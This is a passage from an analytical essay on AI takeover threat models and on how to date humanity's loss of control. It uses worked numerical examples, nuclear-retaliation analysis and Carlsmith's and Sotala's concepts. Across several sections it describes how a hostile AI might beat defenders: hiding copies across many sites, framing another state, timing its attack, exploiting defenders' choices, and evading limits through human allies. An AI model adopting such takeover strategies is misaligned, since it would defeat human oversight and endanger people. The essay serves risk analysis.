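Weisiger thinks the best plan may still be a gamble. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on a successful deception, and French and British generals could have cut off and encircled the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner. An advanced AI could find the best available plan and still risk failure. Like today's AI models, it might also have blind spots that its enemies could learn to exploit.

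New weapons also lead to new defences. In Ukraine, both sides have responded to drones with jamming equipment and nets, and any especially useful machine becomes an obvious target. An army run by AI would have to keep replacing lost equipment, so factory output would limit it however well it planned. Even cyberattacks, where Weisiger thinks advanced AI could most plausibly outperform people, would be difficult against systems with no connection to outside networks.

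Weisiger's examples mostly involve opponents of roughly similar strength, and he writes about states that use AI rather than an AI acting for itself. He agrees that a military unprepared for modern warfare should not fight a conventional war against an elite one. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to cavalry from 1825 facing a modern military. If the gap were that large, Weisiger's examples would be weak evidence about the result.

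Weisiger adds that military victory doesn't guarantee political control, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq. He doubts that any message could make people act against their core interests, and thinks suspicion of AI propaganda could make them resist harder. Such resistance would be a serious problem for an AI that needed people's labour or obedience, but much less of one for an AI that could run its own power stations and didn't care whether people survived.

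### Changing the rules of the game

A chess program can calculate far ahead because it sees the whole board and knows exactly what each move does. An AI planning a takeover would have to guess whether a hospital had paper records or how an army would react when its radios failed, and some of those guesses would be wrong.

A chess program also starts with as many pieces as its opponent. Even Stockfish would lose to an ordinary player if it had only a king and three pawns. People begin with nearly all the armies, factories and power stations, so an AI would first have to acquire enough of its own, or take control of theirs, without provoking a response that stopped it.

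Defenders can also change the rules. They can disconnect the AI, use another AI against it (as Buterin hopes they will), or slow decisions down so that its speed matters less. Changing the rules worked on a small scale in the persuasion experiments, where extra practice barely helped the debaters but limits on the length and speed of the AI's messages removed its advantage. A government could set similar limits on AI advice during emergencies, although a hostile AI might get around them by using human allies or several accounts.

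MIRI thinks people would find a superintelligence harder to beat in the real world than at chess, because it would have far more options than they could anticipate. This is plausible for an AI that already has money, equipment and allies, but less convincing for one locked in a well-guarded data centre, where people still decide which options it has.

### Nuclear retaliation as the hardest test

Nuclear retaliation is perhaps the hardest response to defeat, because it can work even if only a few weapons survive. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discussed it with Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025. They mostly considered whether AI could let one state disarm another.

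Lalwani describes three ways an attacker might try to avoid retaliation. It could destroy the other side's whole arsenal at once, disable the networks through which leaders order a launch, or build missile defences good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. All three would be very difficult. Submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, where radar is of little use, and are so quiet that they sometimes collide without detecting each other. The defending state can also respond with decoys, jamming and faster mobile launchers, often without advanced technology of its own.

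An attacker can't fully rehearse such a strike either. It can run simulations or practise against its own forces, but only a real attack would show whether it had found every submarine or whether its malware worked on the enemy's actual network. Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty. The president might not believe it, and even if he did, he might not trust it enough to start a nuclear war.

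A success rate of 95% may not be nearly enough. If an attacker destroyed 95% of an arsenal of 500 warheads, 25 would remain. The numbers are also bad if 95% is the chance of destroying each submarine. With ten submarines at sea and independent results, the chance of destroying them all would be

$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$

If an attacker had an independent 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, there would be a 40% chance that at least one survived. According to Winter-Levy, one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. To have a 95% chance of destroying all ten, the attacker would need about a 99.5% chance against each.

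Winter-Levy and Lalwani therefore think it unlikely that AI will let a state dominate its nuclear rivals in this way. But Winter-Levy says much depends on whether AI improves faster than threatened states can adapt. If it does, there could be dangerous periods when an arsenal is vulnerable. The defending state might not notice, because better analysis of existing satellite pictures is much harder to detect than large numbers of new sensors in the ocean.

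pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, reaches a more alarming conclusion. The blogger argues that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike technically feasible for the United States or China in the 2030s, mainly by making known but unaffordable systems cheap enough to build. This might take two to five years from the time a country had a sufficient lead. Defenders could expand their arsenals, keep more forces on alert or form alliances, but an attacker with better AI could answer each countermeasure faster than they could produce the next.

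This is one person's qualitative analysis, and it does not consider political feasibility. pimpale says much of the information needed for a better analysis is secret. pimpale and Winter-Levy agree that the relative speed of attackers and defenders is crucial, but pimpale is much more confident that the attacker would be faster. Winter-Levy thinks physical limits would remain even if AI progress were very fast, and that governments would still need time to test and adopt new weapons.

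An AI acting for itself might not need to pass the same test. American leaders did not use their atomic monopoly to start a preventive war, and Winter-Levy thinks public opinion and moral norms were part of the reason. An AI might not be constrained by either. pimpale also notes that what counts as a successful strike depends on how much retaliation the attacker will accept. For most governments, losing two large cities would be a catastrophe, but an AI might accept that loss if enough of its computers, factories and power supplies survived.

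Defenders might also not know what to target. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could spread across many sites, some underground or hidden among people's own computers. A government can threaten an enemy's capital, but it can't usefully threaten to bomb its own data centres if an AI has copies elsewhere. The government might even retaliate against another country that the AI had framed for the attack.

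Still, a nuclear war would threaten an AI that depended on ordinary power grids and on chips made by people. How much the threat of retaliation deterred it would depend on its goals and on how well it could manage without human industry. The difficulty of a perfect first strike is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will let one state conquer another, but a weaker reason to think that nuclear weapons protect people from an AI.

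### An advantage that hardly depends on the response

Even if an AI outmatched people by as much as the chess engine Stockfish does, its advantage would still be relative to them. But its chance of success might be almost the same whatever they did.

We can measure how much a plan's success depends on the response by subtracting its lowest probability of success from its highest:

$D(a) = \max_{r \in R_t} s(a,r) - \min_{r \in R_t} s(a,r)$

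In the worked example, the sudden attack's probability of success ranged from 0.10 to 0.98, so $D$ was 0.88. If an AI had a plan that succeeded at least 97% of the time against every feasible response, $D$ could be no more than 0.03. The AI would have an advantage against every response, and we could predict the result without studying the defenders' politics or habits. We would still have to know which responses were feasible to establish the 97%.

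Researchers can't safely run this test on the whole world, but they can run smaller versions. They could have the same AI attack a practice network with no defenders, then with an average security team, then with the best team available, and repeat the test with each new model. The results would support the comparison with chess, at least for computer security, if the defenders' skill made less difference with each new model, and would count against it if better teams or new rules kept restoring the defence.

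## What this means for dating the loss of control

Anyone who dates humanity's loss of control to the day an AI first has a decisive strategic advantage needs to say which kind of advantage they mean, because each kind can begin on a different day. An AI may have an advantage against defenders' likely responses long before it has one against every response, and defenders may still be able to stop it in between.

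### An AI that outgrows its defenders

Suppose we could measure an AI's strength on a single scale and say, for each response, the greatest strength it would stop. Nobody has such a scale, and the numbers here are invented. The AI starts at 50 and gains 10 points a month. Defenders' likely response, such as patching software and issuing warnings, stops an AI with a strength of up to 80. Their best feasible response, such as finding and deleting every copy of the AI, stops one with a strength of up to 100 at the start, and that limit rises by 5 points a month as their tools improve.

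| Month | Strength of the AI | Likely response stops up to | Best feasible response stops up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
| 3 | 80 | 80 | 115 |
| 4 | 90 | 80 | 120 |
| 7 | 120 | 80 | 135 |
| 10 | 150 | 80 | 150 |
| 12 | 170 | 80 | 160 |

After month 3 the AI would beat the likely response. It passes the best response when

$50 + 10t = 100 + 5t$

which gives $t = 10$.

Month 3 is not a point of no return, although an estimate based only on what defenders would probably do would date the loss of control to then. If defenders unexpectedly have the best response in place at month 4, they can still stop the AI, because that response stops strengths up to 120 and the AI has reached only 90.

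If the best response takes three months to put in place, defenders have to start by month 7. A government that started at month 8 would finish at month 11, when the AI would have a strength of 160 and the response could stop only 155. At month 7, the AI is still 15 points weaker than the best response could handle, so an inspector who compared the two numbers then might well report that there was time to spare.

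Month 7 is the deadline only if the AI doesn't act before month 10. To stop an attack at month 5, defenders would have to start at month 2, when the AI is still too weak to beat even the likely response. pimpale thinks anyone almost certain to win would have a strong incentive to take the first workable chance, because competitors might catch up. An AI less sure of winning might prefer to wait and grow. The last useful starting date therefore depends on the AI's plans as well as the defenders' speed.

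As in the earlier worked example, a scare could take away the AI's advantage against the likely responses, so gaining that advantage is not a true point of no return. Suppose there is a 10% chance that defenders will have the best response in place when the AI attacks. An attack between months 3 and 10 would then succeed 90% of the time. If a scare in month 5 raised the defenders' chance to 30%, an attack from then until month 10 would succeed only 70% of the time, which is below the 80% threshold.

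An AI that can see which response defenders choose may be sure of winning before month 10. Suppose it has two plans of attack, and defenders can prepare their best response to only one of them. Against the other plan, they can stop an AI only up to strength 110. After month 6, the AI can win by seeing which plan they have prepared for and using the other. It won't have a single plan that beats every response until four months later. Defenders would gain those four months if they could keep their choice secret.

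The date at which the AI passes the best response is also very sensitive to how fast that response improves. If it improves by $g$ points a month, the AI passes it after

$t = \frac{50}{10 - g}$

months. With $g = 5$ this takes 10 months, with $g = 8$ it takes 25, and with $g = 9$ it takes 50. If the best response improves by 10 points a month, the AI never passes it, although it still passes the likely response at month 3. A forecaster who was slightly wrong about the defenders' progress could therefore be wrong by years about the date, even with a perfect forecast of the AI's.

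Delaney similarly thinks China is unlikely to lose its power if its AI always stays nearly as good as America's. People facing a hostile AI can't count as easily on keeping up, because they may need other AIs to improve their best response, and those AIs might be hostile too.

### What becomes of the four-step argument

According to the argument introduced at the start, an AI with a decisive strategic advantage would succeed if it tried to take over, so nothing defenders do after it gains that advantage matters, and humanity has lost control even if the AI waits.

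If the advantage is only against the likely responses, the argument fails at its third step. The AI would probably succeed partly because of what defenders would probably do, so it doesn't follow that what they do makes no difference. A doctor may correctly predict that a patient will die because he refuses antibiotics, but that doesn't show that the antibiotics wouldn't work.

The third step follows only if the advantage holds against every response that is still feasible. If the AI waits, these include every response defenders could finish before it acts. Suppose again that the best response takes three months to prepare and nobody has started. An AI that attacks without warning at month 4 beats everything defenders could still do, because they have only the likely response ready. If it waits, it could lose that advantage, because defenders can start preparing that day and by month 7 be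 able to stop a strength of 135, when the AI has reached 120.

In chess, too, a player who can force checkmate has a won game, but one careless move may let the opponent escape. When people say that a game was decided thirty moves before the end, they assume that the winner played well enough afterwards. A patient AI is more like a player who keeps passing while the opponent moves, so its advantage has to last until it acts.

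In the example, the AI can wait without losing its advantage from month 10 if defenders can carry out the best response immediately, or from month 7 if they need three months and haven't started. The AI keeps growing faster than the best response, so defenders who start later never catch up. From that month on, the whole argument is correct, and humanity has lost control even if nothing visible happens for years.

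The argument is therefore sound for an AI that could beat every feasible response and could still do so after a delay. The usual evidence for its first step often supports only the weaker claim that the AI could beat the likely responses. Examples include stories in which nobody suspects the AI and forecasts that governments will argue for too long.

### Planning by the earlier date

Still, a good argument for using the earlier date is that a response protects people only if defenders make it. If defenders are certain to go on patching software and issuing warnings, the AI will win whenever it tries after month 3, even though a better response would have worked until month 10.

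Kokotajlo was writing for people planning their careers, most of whom can't order a government to act. A researcher who expects officials to ignore the danger should aim to finish useful work before month 3. Work finished in month 6 may help only if the officials have changed their minds.

This is good advice for someone who has to take the defenders' conduct as given, but a minister who could order the best response is in a different position. If advisers tell the minister at month 4 that humanity lost control at month 3, the minister may give up, and the AI may win partly because of that advice. A minister who hears that the deadline is month 7 may make the opposite mistake and do nothing until then, although the AI might attack at month 5 or the preparations might take longer than planned. It makes sense to prepare for the earlier date while it is still ahead, and to keep trying after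 it has passed.

Some writers distinguish the time when people can no longer switch AI off from the time when they no longer want to, because their economies, armies or even romantic relationships have become entangled with it. They expect the unwillingness to come earlier and to be about as hard to reverse. Others object that political will comes and goes, so losing it isn't a point of no return. One answer is that institutions might become so captive that nobody is left with any independent will to govern. That would be a point of no return only if defenders could no longer do anything to restore the institutions' independence, so a government that merely didn't want to act this year would not have reached it.

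### Influence lost by degrees

In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, one reader objected that a point of no return exists only relative to what people could do about the outcome, whereas a takeover is an event in the world. The reader compared it to catching a falling ball in a net. Suppose the net can hold a ball moving at up to 10 metres a second. A dropped ball reaches that speed in about one second, and after that it is too late to catch it. If the net can hold a ball moving twice as fast, it is too late after about two seconds. Nobody can name the moment without knowing which net is available, so it would be a mistake to work out the moment first and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

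The same reader doubted that people would lose their influence over AI at any identifiable time. In this reader's view, people lost some of it when OpenAI was founded, and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop his other work for AI alignment. Another reader suggested that if safe AI is impossible, the point of no return was 1837, and that things might have gone better if the computing pioneer Charles Babbage had kept quiet.

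Kokotajlo replied that he meant the day when most of the influence people have now is gone, so whatever earlier generations lost doesn't count. This excludes 1837 but leaves open how much is "most". Suppose that a response begun today has a 90% chance of preventing a takeover, and that each month of delay lowers the chance by 8 percentage points. Half of that chance is gone shortly before month 6, and nine-tenths shortly after month 10. Both are reasonable dates for the loss of control, although nothing special happens in either month. A single date would be a much better approximation if the chance fell from 85% to 5% within a few days.

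Influence may also rise before it falls. As another reader pointed out, people today are trying to shape an outcome they can't see. They will have less time later, but they may know much more about which measures work.

A gradual takeover is especially hard to date because there may be no attack for defenders to notice. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, describes one in which companies, governments and individuals hand over more and more tasks to AIs because it is profitable. People know this is risky, but they have built so much around the AIs that they let this continue until the AIs are making all the decisions. In another scenario, an AI only gives a company advice, but nobody dares to go against it because it has always been right.

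Another approach is to identify the decisions that matter instead of the day when it becomes too late. *What's going on with 'crunch time'?* (rosehadshar, 2023) describes the decisions that affect how transformative AI turns out as differing in importance and in how easily a given person can influence them, which depends, for instance, on how many steps removed that person is from the US president. An engineer's best opportunity might be designing a data centre's emergency switch, two years before a minister has to decide whether to use it. A list of such decisions would usually help either of them more than a single date, though it would be harder to forecast and to compare with other people's forecasts.

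### Vulnerability before dominance

Carlsmith also describes a vulnerability condition, which can arise before an AI is certain to win. An AI creates this condition when, if people made no active effort to restrict its options, some course of action would give it a non-trivial chance of gaining power against their wishes. Suppose that ordinary obstacles, without special monitoring or security, stop an AI with a strength of up to 60 on the invented scale. The AI would then create a vulnerability condition after month 1. People would still be in control, but only because their restrictions worked or because the AI didn't want to take over.

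Carlsmith separates two sources of safety. A company might still be trying to block every dangerous option, or it might know that its AI could get past its security and be counting on the AI not to try. He calls the second case vulnerability to motivations.

He also distinguishes local from global vulnerability. If an AI could manipulate its training to stop people changing its values, but couldn't escape or take over, the vulnerability would be local. It becomes global when a failure would have a non-trivial chance of ending in a full-scale loss of control. He again asks how easy a takeover would be, and whether one AI could do it alone or several would have to coordinate.

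A decisive strategic advantage for one AI is roughly the case where vulnerability is global, takeover is easy and no other AI is needed. The other cases cover dangers that a search for one dominant AI would miss, but each distinction still depends partly on defenders:

| Distinction | What still depends on defenders |
|---|---|
| Local or global | Whether people could recover from a failure |
| Easy or not | How much effective resistance the AI would meet |
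| One AI or several | Whether other AIs would help people stop it |
| Coordinated or not | Whether people could detect or disrupt the coordination, or deal with one escape before the next |

Carlsmith asks what would happen without active restrictions, which removes some of the uncertainty about how defenders would behave. He admits that the phrase is a bit unclear, and suggests imagining a highly incautious developer who isn't worried about the AI at all. But the danger also depends on defenders other than the developer. A careless company's AI would be less dangerous in a world with secure software and many loyal AIs than in a world with neither.

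Even if no single AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, Carlsmith expects the default path to superintelligence to lead to some kind of global vulnerability condition. His best guess is that even a minimal superintelligence could easily break out of the best security people could provide today, and that several routes to takeover would then be plausible. This estimate concerns present defences, so it doesn't give a date for the loss of control.

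### Catastrophe before dominance

An AI could also do enormous harm without coming close to ruling the world. Sotala says it has a major strategic advantage if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". He defines such a risk as one that might seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill at least ten million people. At month 2 in the example, the AI has a strength of 70 and would lose to the likely response, but it might release a deadly disease before defenders stopped it. It wouldn't have to be superintelligent either, because skill in biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation might be enough.

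It may seem odd that an AI would attack when it expected to lose, but Sotala points out that waiting can be worse if it has rivals. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of success today and would have a 50% chance next month. There is also a 50% chance that another AI will move before then and make success impossible. The chance of success from waiting is only

$0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$

so the AI does better to attack now. Several AIs reasoning in this way could cause a series of catastrophes, although none of them ever had an advantage against even the likely responses.

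A major strategic advantage is easier to get than a decisive one, but it also depends on defenders. Sotala calls the dangerous level of ability "highly contextual" because how skilled an AI must be at biological warfare to create a major risk depends on the world's defences. If Buterin's filters and ultraviolet lamps worked as he hopes, an AI would need a much more dangerous disease to kill the same number of people. The level also depends on what the AI has access to. A person with the authority to use a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with only human intelligence, and an AI might need little more if people gave it similar authority.

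A failed attack could make a later loss of control happen sooner. Sotala worries that a catastrophe might weaken institutions and make it harder to coordinate and plan, which would help the next hostile AI. If the catastrophe reduced the starting strength of the best response from 100 to 75, the AI in the example would overtake that response at month 5 instead of month 10. But a catastrophe could also frighten governments into making the best response when they would otherwise have done very little. The effect on the date would depend on whether the survivors could still act on what they had learned.

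### What a clear claim has to state

Someone who says that an AI has a decisive strategic advantage, or will have one by a certain date, should be able to answer these questions:

- **Which AI?** The claim should say how many copies of the AI are running and what computers, equipment and access they have. Carlsmith suggests counting every copy of a model as a separate AI, so on his terms a thousand copies working together would be a case of coordination.
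- **Which defenders?** They might be the AI's developer, one government or everyone who could resist, with or without AIs of their own.
- **Which responses?** The AI might beat only what defenders will probably do, or everything they could feasibly do. The claim should also say whether they can respond before an attack or only after it begins.
- **What probability?** An AI with a 10% chance of success is very dangerous, but it isn't in the same position as one with a 95% chance.
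- **What time?** The claim needs a date for the attempt and an estimate of how long the attempt would take. pimpale asks whether someone who controlled a superintelligence for only a few hours could use it to dominate the world, or would need days. A claim that people have already lost control must also say that the advantage would last if the AI waited.

For example, someone might claim that if a certain company's newest model tried to take over in June, with a million copies running on the company's own computers, it would have at least an 80% chance of succeeding within a year. The claim would cover any response that the world's governments and other AI companies could make with the staff, equipment and legal powers they have in June. A critic could dispute it by naming a response, showing that those governments or companies could carry it out in time, and explaining why it would bring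 the AI's chance below 80%.
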